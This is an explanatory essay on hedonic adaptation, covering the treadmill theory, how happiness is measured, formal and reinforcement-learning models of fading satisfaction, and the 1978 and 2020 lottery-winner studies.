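# Hedonic adaptation and the design of lasting satisfaction

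## What hedonic adaptation is and how happiness is measured

Hedonic adaptation is the weakening of a person's emotional response to a circumstance that lasts or keeps recurring. A family that moves from a cramped flat into a roomy one may be delighted for a few months and then hardly notice the extra space. People can also adapt to misfortune. The distress of losing a job often eases somewhat, even while the unemployment continues. Psychologists and economists study adaptation largely to find out whether better conditions can make people lastingly happier if they get used to whatever they receive. The answer matters to a government that builds housing, and it would matter to anyone who designed a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, to look after human happiness.

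*Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society* (Brickman and Campbell, 1971) introduced the hedonic treadmill, on which people keep striving for improvements and end up no happier than before. The two psychologists started from Harry Helson's theory of perception, which *Harry Helson’s Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) traces back to the study of colour vision. Helson held that people judge a weight or a light against the level they have grown used to, and Brickman and Campbell applied this idea to pleasure. In their account, each person has a reference level that comes from past experience, expectation or other people. Experiences feel good or bad depending on whether they are above or below that level, but each new experience also moves the level closer to itself. A pay rise therefore pleases a person only until their reference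 level has risen to match it, after which they feel neutral again.

In *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) explain that if the treadmill theory is right, permanent happiness would take an endless supply of new good things, and any policy meant to raise a whole population's happiness would fail. Brickman and Campbell concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", because almost everything later in life would compare well with it. They thought the way off the treadmill was "abandoning all evaluative judgments", which a planner cannot do for other people.

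The essay argued its case without new data on happiness, and it assumed that the laws of sensation also hold for rewards such as money and prestige. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, consider this assumption too simple. People who live with a disability, for instance, may change what they care about, find ways of coping and get help from those around them, which is not much like an eye adjusting to a dark room. The treadmill owed much of its later fame to a small 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims by Brickman and two other colleagues.

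### Four reasons why satisfaction fades

*Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) defines the term broadly, as any process that reduces the long-term emotional impact of good or bad circumstances. *Hedonic Adaptation to Positive and Negative Experiences* (Lyubomirsky, 2011) adds the condition that the circumstance must stay constant or repeat. For example, the owner of a new mansion adapts to it as long as it stays the same. If she adds a tennis court, a new round of adaptation begins.

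Even with that condition, the word is broad. Klausen and colleagues point out that researchers use it both for the return of measured happiness towards its earlier level and for the psychological process behind that return. Different processes can produce the same decline in measured happiness, and a planner would have to address each one differently. The family in the roomy flat can illustrate four of these processes.

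The simplest case is a weaker response to the same stimulus. The rooms are as large as ever, but walking into them no longer gives any pleasure. Frederick and Loewenstein divide this case into two, using the example of a prisoner. On his first day, a seven-foot cell and a nine-foot cell seem about equally dreadful. If his neutral point then shifts, the seven-foot cell comes to feel ordinary and the nine-foot cell desirable. If he becomes desensitised instead, he cares less about his cell and about the difference between the two. Armenta, Jacobs Bao and colleagues (2014), in *Is Lasting Change Possible?*, use the term hedonic adaptation only for the shift in the neutral point, while Frederick and Loewenstein apply it to both. The distinction matters in practice because a person whose neutral point has moved will still respond to the next improvement, while a desensitised person may not.

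A single past high point can make later circumstances seem worse by contrast, even if it is never repeated. Suppose the family once spent a month in a borrowed villa and has found every home since a little shabby. Frederick and Loewenstein cite the memoirs of Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes fleeing the 1917 revolution and who, it seems, felt poor for the rest of their lives because they kept comparing their circumstances with wealth they had last had decades earlier. If their reference level had simply followed recent experience, the feeling should have worn off. Memoirs are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they do suggest that one extraordinary gift could leave a person less satisfied with everything that comes after it.

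Aspirations can also rise, as when the family still enjoys the rooms but has come to think that a proper home has a garden. Lyubomirsky, in a model she developed with the psychologist Kennon Sheldon, distinguishes this from the fading of emotion, in which the good feelings that a change brought become fewer. When aspirations rise, the good events keep coming, but the person now takes them for granted and expects more. People can even raise their standards in anticipation of a change. Frederick and Loewenstein report that the income people regard as sufficient depends partly on what they expect in future, and that prisoners often find the last days of a sentence the most frustrating, presumably because they have begun to compare prison with freedom.

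Comparison with other people, the last of these, differs from the rest because it takes effect immediately. If a housing programme gives every family in the street the same larger flat, nobody's standing changes, and any pleasure that depends on having a better home than the neighbours never appears. Brickman and Campbell built such comparisons into their theory. The economist Richard Easterlin's *Building a Better Theory of Well-Being* (2003) lists hedonic adaptation and social comparison as two separate reasons why a higher income brings no lasting gain in well-being. So if a country's incomes rise while its average happiness stays flat, that is not enough to show that anyone there adapted.

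### Complete and incomplete adaptation

The hedonic treadmill is the strong claim that adaptation is complete, so that better conditions never raise happiness for long. In the 1971 version, people returned to a neutral state. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, reject the idea that this state is neutral. In a review of studies from many groups, about three quarters of the samples reported more pleasant than unpleasant feeling. Later theorists therefore replaced the neutral state with a set point, the level of happiness to which a person returns after events. It differs from person to person and is usually above neutral. The revised theory still implies that better conditions, such as better housing, bring no lasting gain in happiness, whether a person's set point is high or low.

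Adaptation is incomplete when the effect of a change fades but never disappears entirely. Diener and colleagues conclude that the strong claim is untenable, since adaptation can take years and in some cases never finishes, though they also hold that people adapt to many events, often quickly. The difference matters to anyone trying to improve people's lives, because an improvement has a lasting benefit only if adaptation to it is incomplete. Even then, the lasting benefit is smaller than the first few months suggest, by an amount that still has to be determined.

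### Life satisfaction and felt happiness

Researchers mostly measure happiness by asking people about their life satisfaction or their felt happiness. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life. A typical question is "All things considered, how satisfied are you with your life these days?", answered from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). Felt happiness is how good or bad a person's moods and emotions are. A typical question is "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?", also answered from 0 to 10. Other surveys ask about a list of pleasant and unpleasant feelings and subtract the unpleasant total from the pleasant one.

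Life satisfaction and daily mood can change independently. To judge how satisfied they are with life, people need a standard of what a good life would be, and that standard can change. A question about mood asks only how a particular day felt. In *Is Happiness Relative?* (1991), the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven argues that contentment is largely a comparison of life as it is with life as it should be, while mood draws on whether a person's innate needs are met, and these needs do not adjust to just any conditions. If so, rising aspirations could lower a person's life satisfaction and leave their daily mood much as it was. A person whose needs are unmet might also feel wretched despite expecting very little of life.

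Life satisfaction and positive emotions can change in opposite directions after the same event, such as the birth of a child. Armenta and colleagues describe a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, in which parents' life satisfaction rose after a birth and then dropped rapidly back towards its earlier level. Their positive emotions became less frequent just after the birth and more frequent as time went on. A researcher who had asked only about life satisfaction would have seen the initial gain fade and missed the emotional improvement. Diener and colleagues found a similar split by age in surveys from Australia and 42 other national samples. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings both declined over the same stretch of life in which satisfaction with work and home rose.

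In her review, Lyubomirsky gives the distinction less weight and assumes that the various measures correlate well enough to give similar results if one were swapped for another. That may be a fair working rule for telling happy people from unhappy ones, but the childbirth result is a reason to doubt it for changes over time, which are what adaptation is about. The whole field has an awkward mismatch, because hedonic adaptation is defined in terms of emotional responses, while many of the best long-running studies measured how people judged their lives.

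### Effects in standard deviations

Surveys also use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Suppose life satisfaction in a country averages 7 out of 10 with an SD of 2 points, meaning roughly two thirds of people answer between 5 and 9. A group of families there moves into better housing. Their average rises from 6.0 before the move to 7.0 soon after, then settles at 6.4 five years later, while similar families who did not move stay at 6.0 throughout.

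The early gain is 1.0 point, or 0.5 SD, and the lasting gain is 0.4 points, or 0.2 SD, so adaptation has removed 60 per cent of the early gain. If the treadmill theory were right, the final score would have returned to 6.0.

Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 SD small and one of 0.8 SD large. Diener and colleagues cite a much larger effect from survey data, in which people officially certified as completely disabled rated their lives 1.20 SD lower than they had before. On the imaginary scale above, that is a drop of 2.4 points, enough to move a person from 8 to 5.6. Because 5.6 is still above the middle of the scale, an observer might easily take it as a sign of successful adaptation. Diener and colleagues therefore compare such losses with the ordinary spread between people rather than with the ends of the scale.

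### What a test of adaptation requires

Researchers cannot tell from a survey taken at one time whether people have adapted to a change. Suppose a survey finds that people who moved into better housing five years ago are as happy as people who did not. The movers may have been delighted at first and then adapted. They may never have cared about the move. Or they may have started out less happy than the others and made a gain that lasted.

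A good test therefore measures the same people before the change, soon after it and much later, and compares them with a group who did not go through the change. Without the first measurement, as Lyubomirsky notes, researchers can't tell whether or how much people adapted. The second shows whether people reacted to the change in the first place. The comparison group helps researchers separate the effects of the change from those of ageing, a recession or other events over the years. It also helps them account for regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen at an unusually low point to improve whether or not anyone helps them. But the two groups have to be alike to begin with. Frederick and Loewenstein mention that habitual joggers bear the pain of cold better than other people do. Jogging may have dulled their sensitivity, or people who tolerate discomfort may be more likely to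 take up jogging. Where possible, assigning the change at random removes this doubt.

The timing of the first measurement also matters, because people can start reacting before an event happens. Armenta and colleagues cite one study in which women reported higher well-being up to three years before the birth of a child, and another in which people's well-being was already declining in the years before a divorce. A "before" measurement taken in the preceding month would have missed the start of these changes. Adaptation is also hard to detect when the circumstance itself keeps changing. A patient with multiple sclerosis may adapt to each new impairment and still feel worse every year, because the disease progresses faster than the patient adapts. Finally, a scale shift, which is a change in what a person means by a given number, could be mistaken for adaptation or conceal it.

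Few studies meet all of these conditions, but those that meet only some can still be informative. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a study in which the psychologist Neil Weinstein interviewed residents near a new highway four months and sixteen months after it opened. Their irritation at the noise had not declined, and the share who said they would be unable to adjust to it had risen from 30 to 52 per cent. The study shows that people failed to get used to the noise over the course of a year, but it cannot show how much the road reduced their happiness, because Weinstein had no measurement from before the opening.

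A five-year study of senior managers, which both Lyubomirsky and Armenta and colleagues discuss, comes closer to the full design. It measured the managers' job satisfaction before and after they voluntarily changed jobs. Satisfaction jumped when they started the new job and fell back to its earlier level within a year, while it stayed fairly steady among managers who did not move. Those who changed jobs more than once went through the same rise and fall each time. This looks like complete adaptation, but the managers had been relatively dissatisfied in the year before they left, so they returned to a low level, and job satisfaction is only one part of life satisfaction.

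## Models of why satisfaction fades

Psychologists and economists have built models to predict how fast the pleasure of better conditions fades, how much of it lasts, and whether ten small improvements do more good than one large one. Their predictions differ, mainly because the models are based on different assumptions about what people compare their circumstances with.

### Adaptation levels, ranges and opponent processes

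In Helson's adaptation-level theory, the neutral point is a weighted average of the thing in front of a person, its surroundings and what the person remembers. Helson usually took a geometric average, which treats every doubling as an equal step. Suppose a family moves from a flat of 40 square metres to one of 80. On the first day, their idea of a normal flat is still about 40 square metres. Once the two flats count equally, it has risen to about 57, and as the old flat loses its weight it approaches 80, where the new flat feels ordinary. The theory therefore predicts complete adaptation if the old flat drops out of the average, and incomplete adaptation if memory keeps it there.

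In the range-frequency theory that the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, people judge an experience partly by where it falls between the worst and the best they have in mind, and partly by how many of the other experiences it is better than. Take five dinners whose quality is 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. If the two factors count equally, the dinners get an average judgement of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a single banquet of quality 20 is added, the five dinners are as good as before, but their average judgement falls to 0.27 because they now sit near the bottom of a much longer range. In Helson's theory, one banquet among hundreds of dinners would barely move the average that people judge by. Parducci's theory is a better fit for the Russian émigrés who seemed to go on feeling poor decades after they lost their fortunes.

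In this theory, a permanent improvement raises satisfaction only as long as the person remembers how things were before. If every dinner improves by 5 and the person still remembers the worst of the old ones, the average judgement rises to 0.69. Once the person forgets the old dinners, it returns to 0.50. Parducci concluded that people are happiest when their best experiences are also their most common ones, and that a rare treat can make them less happy overall.

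Richard Solomon and John Corbit's opponent-process theory (1974) explains fading satisfaction without a reference level. In their account, anything that arouses a strong feeling also sets off an opposite reaction, which starts slowly, outlasts its cause and grows stronger as the person repeats the experience. Suppose a new pleasure has an intensity of 10 and the opposing reaction builds up to 4. The person feels 10 at first and then settles at 6. If the pleasure stops, they drop to −4 for a while before recovering. After many repetitions the opposing reaction might reach 9, so that the person settles at only 1 during the pleasure and drops to −9 when it stops. The theory applies most obviously to drug dependence, but it also covers unpleasant experiences. Novice parachutists feel terror during a jump, while experienced ones feel much less fear and a longer elation afterwards.

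Solomon and Corbit's theory predicts that satisfaction will peak soon after a permanent improvement and then settle at a lower level, which may still be above zero. It also predicts that people will suffer if they lose something they had almost stopped enjoying. But Solomon and Corbit were thinking of experiences that start and stop, and it isn't clear that living in a better flat counts as a repeated experience.

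### One large rise or ten small ones

The simplest formal model keeps only Helson's moving neutral point. Call a person's circumstance x and their reference level r. Feeling is the gap between the two, and in each period r closes a fixed fraction a of that gap:

feeling = x − r

next period's r = r + a(x − r)

Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, take this rule from earlier work by Luc Wathieu, a marketing researcher. If *a* is 0, people never adapt. If *a* is 1, they compare each year only with the year before.

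If a is 0.5, a person who starts out neutral and gets a single rise of 10 feels 10 in the first year, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third and so on, for a total of 20. If they instead get ten yearly rises of 1, their feeling starts at 1, climbs towards 2 and fades after the last rise, and the total is again 20. Timing doesn't affect the total because each unit of improvement eventually produces 1/a units of feeling, whenever it arrives.

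That result holds only if feeling is strictly proportional to the gap. Most people would probably not enjoy a gap of 10 ten times as much as a gap of 1. If feeling is the square root of the gap, gradual improvement produces much more satisfaction than the large rise.

| Year | Gap after one rise of 10 | Gap with ten rises of 1 | Square root, one rise | Square root, ten rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
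| 1 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.88 | 1.12 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| 11 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Total over all years | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10.8 | 16.8 |

The advantage of a gradual rise thus comes entirely from the shape of the curve relating feeling to the gap. If feeling were the square of the gap, the sudden rise would come out ahead by about 133 to 35. The square root is the more plausible guess, and Baucells and Sarin use it in their examples, but it is an assumption about how feeling works that nobody derived from the facts of adaptation.

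In the same model, a temporary gift can leave a person worse off overall. A person who has fully adapted to a rise of 10 and then loses it falls 10 below their reference level and has to adapt again. Baucells and Sarin assume, as economists often do, that a loss hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases. With the square root and that multiplier, the gift brings 10.8 units of good feeling and its removal brings 24.3 units of bad feeling.

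Steady improvement can keep satisfaction from fading. If circumstances improve by g every year, the gap settles at g/a, where each year's adaptation offsets that year's improvement. With a = 0.5 and a yearly rise of 1, the person feels 2 for as long as the rises continue, and almost nothing within a few years of the last one. If people respond to proportionate changes, as Helson's geometric average implies, the rises must also keep getting bigger. Keeping the feeling constant would then require compound growth, which at 10 per cent a year doubles a person's circumstances about every seven years and may be hard to sustain.

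The model so far describes complete adaptation. To represent incomplete adaptation, it needs a term that depends on the circumstance itself and never fades, so that feeling is the square root of the gap plus bx, where b is a small number. This term favours giving people everything at once, because under gradual improvement they spend ten years in worse conditions than they could have had. With the figures above, the two policies are equally good when b is about 0.13, which means that about 30 per cent of the first year's feeling is permanent. In the housing example from the previous section, 40 per cent of the early gain lasted, so on these assumptions a planner who held back good housing to release it gradually would make people worse off.

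### The best order of pleasures

Baucells and Sarin ask how somebody with a fixed budget should spread their pleasures over time. They add satiation to the model, meaning the drop in enjoyment from repeating a pleasure within a short time. A heavy lunch, for example, spoils the appetite for dinner, but the effect is gone by the next day. Adaptation is slower and, unlike satiation, it increases desire. A person who has got used to expensive restaurants wants them more, even though they enjoy each visit less.

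If people adapt but don't satiate, the best plan is to start small and consume more in every period, provided their reference level starts low. Early luxury raises the standard for every later period, while luxury in the last period has no later periods to affect. If people satiate but don't adapt, the best plan is to consume a large amount at the start, another at the end and equal amounts in between. If they do both and can choose between two equally good pleasures, the best plan is to alternate between them while spending more over time. In an example with a budget of about 100 over ten periods, the person spends 3.84 on one pleasure, 4.80 on the other, then 5.27 on the first, and so on up to 19.30 in each of the last two periods.

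Variety helps only up to a point in this model, because people suffer when they go without something they have got used to. Baucells and Sarin work out the best plan for choosing among three equally good pleasures. If the person adapts very slowly (a is 0.01 or less), they should rotate through all three. At a = 0.05 they should alternate between two and never take up the third, and at 0.1 or more they should stick to one. Egozcue, Dubra and Fuentes García (2019), in *Optimal consumption sequences under habit formation and satiation*, extend this to many goods. They find that repeating one good forever can be the best plan for certain shapes of the feeling curve, if adaptation matters more than satiation and the person must consume something in every period. It takes experiments to test whether variety and breaks help real people.

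Choosing the most enjoyable option at every moment can lead to less enjoyment overall. In another of Baucells and Sarin's examples, a person chooses between pleasures A and B in each of ten periods. A always gives more enjoyment in the current period, so someone who decides one period at a time always picks A and gets 3.91 units in total. This ranks 88th among the 1,024 possible sequences. The best sequence yields 4.16 by including B early on, which sacrifices some immediate enjoyment but lets the appetite for A recover. Alternating between A and B for most of the periods yields 4.12, which is most of the improvement.

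They also expect adaptation to be slow for what they call basic goods (food, shelter, clothing, sleep and social relationships). They suggest that a person may adapt to a fancy car and still enjoy a good meal with friends. If so, a planner would do better to spend on basic goods than to fine-tune the order of luxuries. But this is a conjecture, and the values of a in their examples are illustrations. *Everything in Moderation*, a later paper on satiation, says that before its own proof of concept nobody knew how to measure how fast satiation wears off.

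### Why evolution might favour a moving reference level

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2007), the economists Rayo and Becker argue that a creature permanently pleased with a good harvest would make worse decisions than one that soon took it for granted, though the first would seem better off. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument that people use to rank their options, and they assume it has two defects. Happiness has upper and lower limits, because the brain can produce only so much pleasure or misery. And people can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

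Imagine a forager whose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and who can't detect differences smaller than 0.05. If the scale is spread evenly over harvests from 0 to 100 kilos of fruit, a tree that should yield 42 kilos feels only 0.02 better than one that should yield 40, and the forager can't choose between them. If the scale covers only harvests between 35 and 45 kilos, the difference is 0.2 and the choice is easy. But if good seasons then lifted every harvest above 45 kilos, every option would be at the top of the scale and the forager would again be unable to choose. The scale therefore has to move up with the harvests, which Rayo and Becker compare to an eye adjusting to the light.

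In their model, the best possible happiness scale is a single step. The forager is happy if the harvest reaches a threshold and unhappy if it falls short, and the threshold is the harvest that a forager making the best choices would expect. They liken this to a firm that pays its staff a bonus for reaching a target, which is most informative when set at the level a hard-working employee should just about reach. The same principle produces both adaptation and social comparison. If harvests tend to persist from one year to the next, last year's harvest is the best guide to this year's, so the forager compares the present with the past. If all foragers share the same weather, the neighbours' harvest helps to separate skill from a good season, so the forager compares himself with the neighbours.

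The model also has an odd implication about envy. People would get used to a neighbour who has always been richer, because his wealth gives them no new information about how well anyone is doing now. A neighbour who has recently overtaken them would bother them far more.

Since the threshold always catches up, happiness depends only on the unpredictable part of each harvest, and expected happiness is the same in every period however rich the forager has become. This is the strong form of the hedonic treadmill, and it does not fit well with the lasting effects of disability that Diener and colleagues reported. Rayo and Becker also limit their claim to traits that evolved among hunter-gatherers and that people still have. Their argument shows that a moving reference level could be useful, but not that natural selection produced one for this reason. It fits the general view in Burnham and Phelan's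 *Biological welfare economics* (2023) that selection shaped human emotions solely to make people behave in ways that help them reproduce, which would imply that there was never any selection pressure for people to be content.

Rayo and Becker consider a tax policy that makes people's incomes rise over their lives, which bears on the choice between sudden and gradual improvement. If the reference level follows past income, the policy might raise long-term happiness, as in the example with ten small rises. If it follows expected income, people will adjust to each rise before it comes and the benefit will disappear, so announcing the schedule in advance could defeat the policy.

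### Simulated agents that are hard to please

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) looked for a different advantage, in learning. They used reinforcement learning, in which a computer program (an "agent") learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An agent normally learns from the reward its task supplies, but they gave some agents an altered reward that could include two more terms. The expectation term is the task reward minus what the agent had come to expect from that action. The comparison term is the task reward minus a fixed aspiration level that the researchers chose. They tried many weights for each term and recorded how much task reward the agents collected over their lifetimes.

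The agents moved around a 7 by 7 grid with walls, a few squares to avoid and one food square worth 1 point per visit. The table gives the average task reward of the best agent of each type.

| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent jumps to a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
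| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because it makes the agent dissatisfied with empty squares. An ordinary agent gives an empty square a value of zero, the same as a square it has never visited, so it wanders at random until it finds the food. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.9 scores every empty square as −0.9 and moves on to a new one. Expectation helps when the food moves. An ordinary agent has learned to value the old food square so highly that it keeps waiting there long after the food has gone. An agent that had come to expect food there scores the empty square well below zero and leaves sooner.

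Of the two terms, only the expectation term resembles hedonic adaptation, because the aspiration level is fixed in these experiments. On its own, the expectation term made almost no difference in the second environment and only a modest one in the first, where results varied widely between runs. The simulations therefore support adaptation mainly in environments that change or where rewards are rare. In a larger 13-by-13 grid, agents with only the comparison term collected 103 points, while agents with both terms collected 130. Some of the comparison-only agents had developed an aversion to the food and stayed near it without eating. Eating sent them back to a part of the grid that they had visited many times and had learned to value less with each visit. The expectation term prevented this by keeping the values that agents assigned to empty squares from falling too low.

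Dissatisfaction doesn't always improve an agent's performance. When Dubey and colleagues had agents choose repeatedly among ten options of nearly equal value, those with an aspiration level collected no more points than the others (about 4,790 in every case) and were less happy throughout, if the altered reward counts as happiness. When the options' values drifted constantly, the agents that did best had an aspiration level that rose at every step. They collected 34,609 points, against 32,220 for ordinary agents, and grew steadily more dissatisfied. An aspiration level that is too high makes an agent perform badly.

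Another reason for caution about the claim that discontent is useful is that it seems to be only one way of getting a learner to explore, and perhaps the one that evolved. In a task with ten clearly different options that stayed the same, the best dissatisfied agent collected 4,796 points. A standard algorithm that tries options when their value is uncertain, without any role for disappointment, collected 4,876. The algorithm did worse than the dissatisfied agents after a sudden change, but it was not designed for such changes.

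### Happiness as prediction error

A prediction error is the difference between what an agent gets and what it expected. Learning algorithms use it to correct their expectations, and cells in the brain that release the chemical dopamine seem to signal something very like it. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose that it is also what happiness is. At each step, an agent has an estimate of all the reward still to come, with distant rewards counting for less. In their definition:

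happiness = reward now + discounted new estimate of future reward − old estimate

Suppose an agent receives 5 points a day and discounts each further day by a tenth, so it values its whole future at 50 points. If its daily reward then rises to 10 and it understands at once that the change is permanent, its estimate doubles to 100. Its happiness that day is the day's reward plus the discounted value of the future, minus its previous estimate, or 10 + 90 − 50 = 50. From the next day on, its happiness is 10 + 90 − 100 = 0, so all the happiness from the permanent improvement comes on the day the agent learns of it.

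Daswani and Leike split happiness into payout and good news about the future. In their example, a plane passenger is enjoying a free drink when she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a better payout than she expected, but the news about her future outweighs it and she is unhappy. They also separate happiness that comes from luck, which averages out over time, from happiness that comes from pessimism, which lasts only while the agent keeps underestimating its world. They prove that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero, whatever it does and however rich the world is.

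An agent could cheat by always expecting the worst. In the example above, an agent that kept its estimate at 50 would score 5 every day. But a pessimistic agent has no reason to try anything, so it does badly and may even end up less happy than an optimistic one that explores and finds something good. Daswani and Leike suggest asking which environment would make a given agent happy, but their theorem implies that no environment can keep an agent happy on average once the agent fully understands it.

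They tested the definition on data from a 2014 study by the neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and three colleagues, in which 18,420 people played a gambling game on their phones. In each of 30 rounds, a player chose between a sure number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three rounds, players rated how happy they were at that moment. Rutledge and colleagues modelled the ratings as a weighted sum, with weights of 0.52 on sure rewards, 0.35 on the expected value of a gamble and 0.80 on the prediction error when the gamble was settled. For example, suppose a player can take a sure 30 points or gamble on 0 or 72. Leaving earlier rounds aside, the sure reward adds 15.6 to happiness. The gamble has an expected value of 36, so winning adds 41.4 and losing takes away 16.2, even though the player's score stays the same after a loss.

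The data were not enough to tell whether prediction error was the right explanation. Rutledge and colleagues' model had an average correlation of 0.60 with each player's ratings, compared with 0.56 for Daswani and Leike's definition and 0.59 for a simple model in which happiness follows the points won. The average round was worth only about 5.5 points, so players had little reason to expect anything, and nearly all of any reward came as a surprise. To separate the effects of reward and surprise, researchers would need to study people who receive large rewards they fully expect. Daswani and Leike also concede that their definition can't explain why some people are consistently happier than others.

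Gershman's *Subjective functions* (2025) uses prediction error to explain how people choose their goals. It suggests that people pursue the goal that offers the most positive surprise, measured as the true value of pursuing it minus their current estimate of that value. A maze is attractive while a person is still working out how to solve it. Once they know the way, their estimate matches the true value and they have no reason to walk it again. In Gershman's view, this is why satisfaction fades after success and why people prefer a salary that rises over the years to one that falls, even when the rising one pays less in total. Such an agent can't please itself by deciding that everything is wonderful, because its expectations would rise to match.

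Gershman also allows the plain value of a goal to carry some weight. If that weight is a fifth, a fully mastered goal keeps a fifth of its appeal. This has the same form as the term that never fades in the simple model above, and it makes adaptation incomplete. His paper is a proposal and reports no new experiments. The findings he cites on adaptation were already well known, so the theory has yet to predict anything new about it.

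### Whether these models describe enjoyment

People can enjoy things that don't surprise them. A hot shower after a cold walk is pleasant even though the walker knew exactly how it would feel and the prediction error is close to zero. Daswani and Leike accept this, and they distinguish pleasure, which corresponds to the reward itself, from happiness, which corresponds to the prediction error. By their definitions, a family that has lived in its roomy flat for ten years would have zero happiness and just as much pleasure as in the first week. Daswani and Leike leave aside whether an agent consciously experiences either of them.

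Neuroscientists make a similar distinction between wanting and liking. Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine left would not go and get food, yet still licked their lips when given something sweet, much as healthy rats do. If dopamine carries the prediction error, this suggests the error drives animals to pursue good things more than it makes them enjoy those things. Dubey and colleagues admit that their simulations do not clearly separate the two.

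A similar objection applies to Rayo and Becker's argument. It requires a signal that helps people choose between options, and such a signal has to be sensitive to differences. But the pleasure of a warm bed or an old friend need not depend entirely on that signal. The models may explain quite well why people who get what they wanted soon want something else, and still be wrong about how much they enjoy what they have. Rutledge's phone game can't settle the matter, because players rated their mood within minutes of winning or losing points, while lasting satisfaction with a better home would have to continue for years.

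## What happened to lottery winners

A lottery gives large sums of money to people by chance, so it comes close to a randomized experiment on adaptation. If the treadmill theory is right, winning should not make people lastingly happier. The most famous study of winners, from 1978, seemed to confirm this, but the largest, from 2020, found that winners were still more satisfied with their lives more than ten years later.

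### Winners and accident victims in 1978

Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery winners and accident victims*, compared 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 controls from the same areas, found through the phone book. Most of the winners had won at least $300,000, and seven had won a million. The researchers also included 29 people paralysed in accidents, who had given interviews for an earlier project. Everyone was asked once to rate how happy they were at present, had been in the past and expected to be in future. They also rated how much pleasure they took in ordinary activities, such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale with a maximum of 5.

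| Group | Past happiness | Present happiness | Future happiness | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 lottery winners | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 22 controls | 3.32 | 3.82 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| 29 accident victims | 4.41 | 2.96 | 4.32 | 3.48 |

The winners were 0.18 points happier than the controls, a gap that chance could easily produce, and they took significantly less pleasure in everyday activities. Brickman and colleagues had predicted both results from Helson's adaptation-level theory. They reasoned that ordinary pleasures would seem dull compared with the thrill of winning, and that the new pleasures the money could buy would become routine. In a second study, they checked whether people who buy lottery tickets differ from people who don't, and whether mentioning the lottery in an interview changes the answers. They concluded that neither explained their results.

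The accident victims were less happy than both other groups. They remembered their past as much happier than the controls remembered theirs. The researchers thought the victims were idealising their past, and that this did not make them happier in the present. Even so, the victims expected to be about as happy in the future as the other two groups expected to be.

Popular accounts often misreport how happy lottery winners are. In a 2004 TED talk, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert said that "lottery winners and paraplegics are equally happy with their lives" a year after the event. Ten years later he admitted that he had misstated the result, as Collins (2018) recounts in *How happy is a paraplegic a year after losing the use of their legs?* By then the talk had reached millions of people. Collins also asks where Gilbert got the figures on his slide, which put both groups at 50 on a scale that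 went up to 70.

Gilbert's correction still described the victims as only slightly less happy than the others, which seems too mild. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) convert the 1978 results into standard deviations (SD), and their figures imply an SD of about 1.1 points for the happiness ratings. The victims' average was 0.86 points below the controls', a large difference of roughly 0.8 SD.

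The researchers didn't follow anyone over time, so the study can't show that anyone adapted. Participants rated their past happiness from memory, so those ratings don't help much. The groups weren't well matched either. Kim and Oswald (2020), in *Happy lottery winners and LT bias*, point out that 32 per cent of the winners (seven people) had no educational qualifications, compared with 18 per cent of the controls (four people). They suspect that the sample was made up of unrepresentative people who were willing to give an interview.

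The study was also too small to detect anything but a very large effect. If two groups of 22 are drawn from the same population, the difference between their averages has a standard error (its typical size from chance alone) of:

√(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.30 SD

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the conventional 5 per cent significance level. This requires a true difference of about 2.8 times the standard error, or roughly 0.85 SD. On the 1978 scale this is about 0.9 points, so the winners would have needed an average of around 4.75 out of 5. If winning the lottery raised happiness by 0.2 SD, a study of this size would miss the effect about nine times in ten. To detect it reliably, researchers would need almost 400 people in each group.

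The observed gap between winners and controls was about 0.17 SD, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.75 SD. The result is therefore compatible with both the treadmill theory and a large gain in happiness.

### Swedish winners after 5 to 22 years

Lindqvist and colleagues studied far more winners. In 2016 Sweden's statistics office sent a questionnaire on their behalf to about 4,800 people who had played one of three lotteries between 1994 and 2011, and 3,362 of them (69 per cent) replied. These respondents had won a total of $277 million after tax, in 2011 prices, 5 to 22 years before the survey. The invitation letter didn't mention lotteries, so that respondents wouldn't feel they had to sound pleased about their prize.

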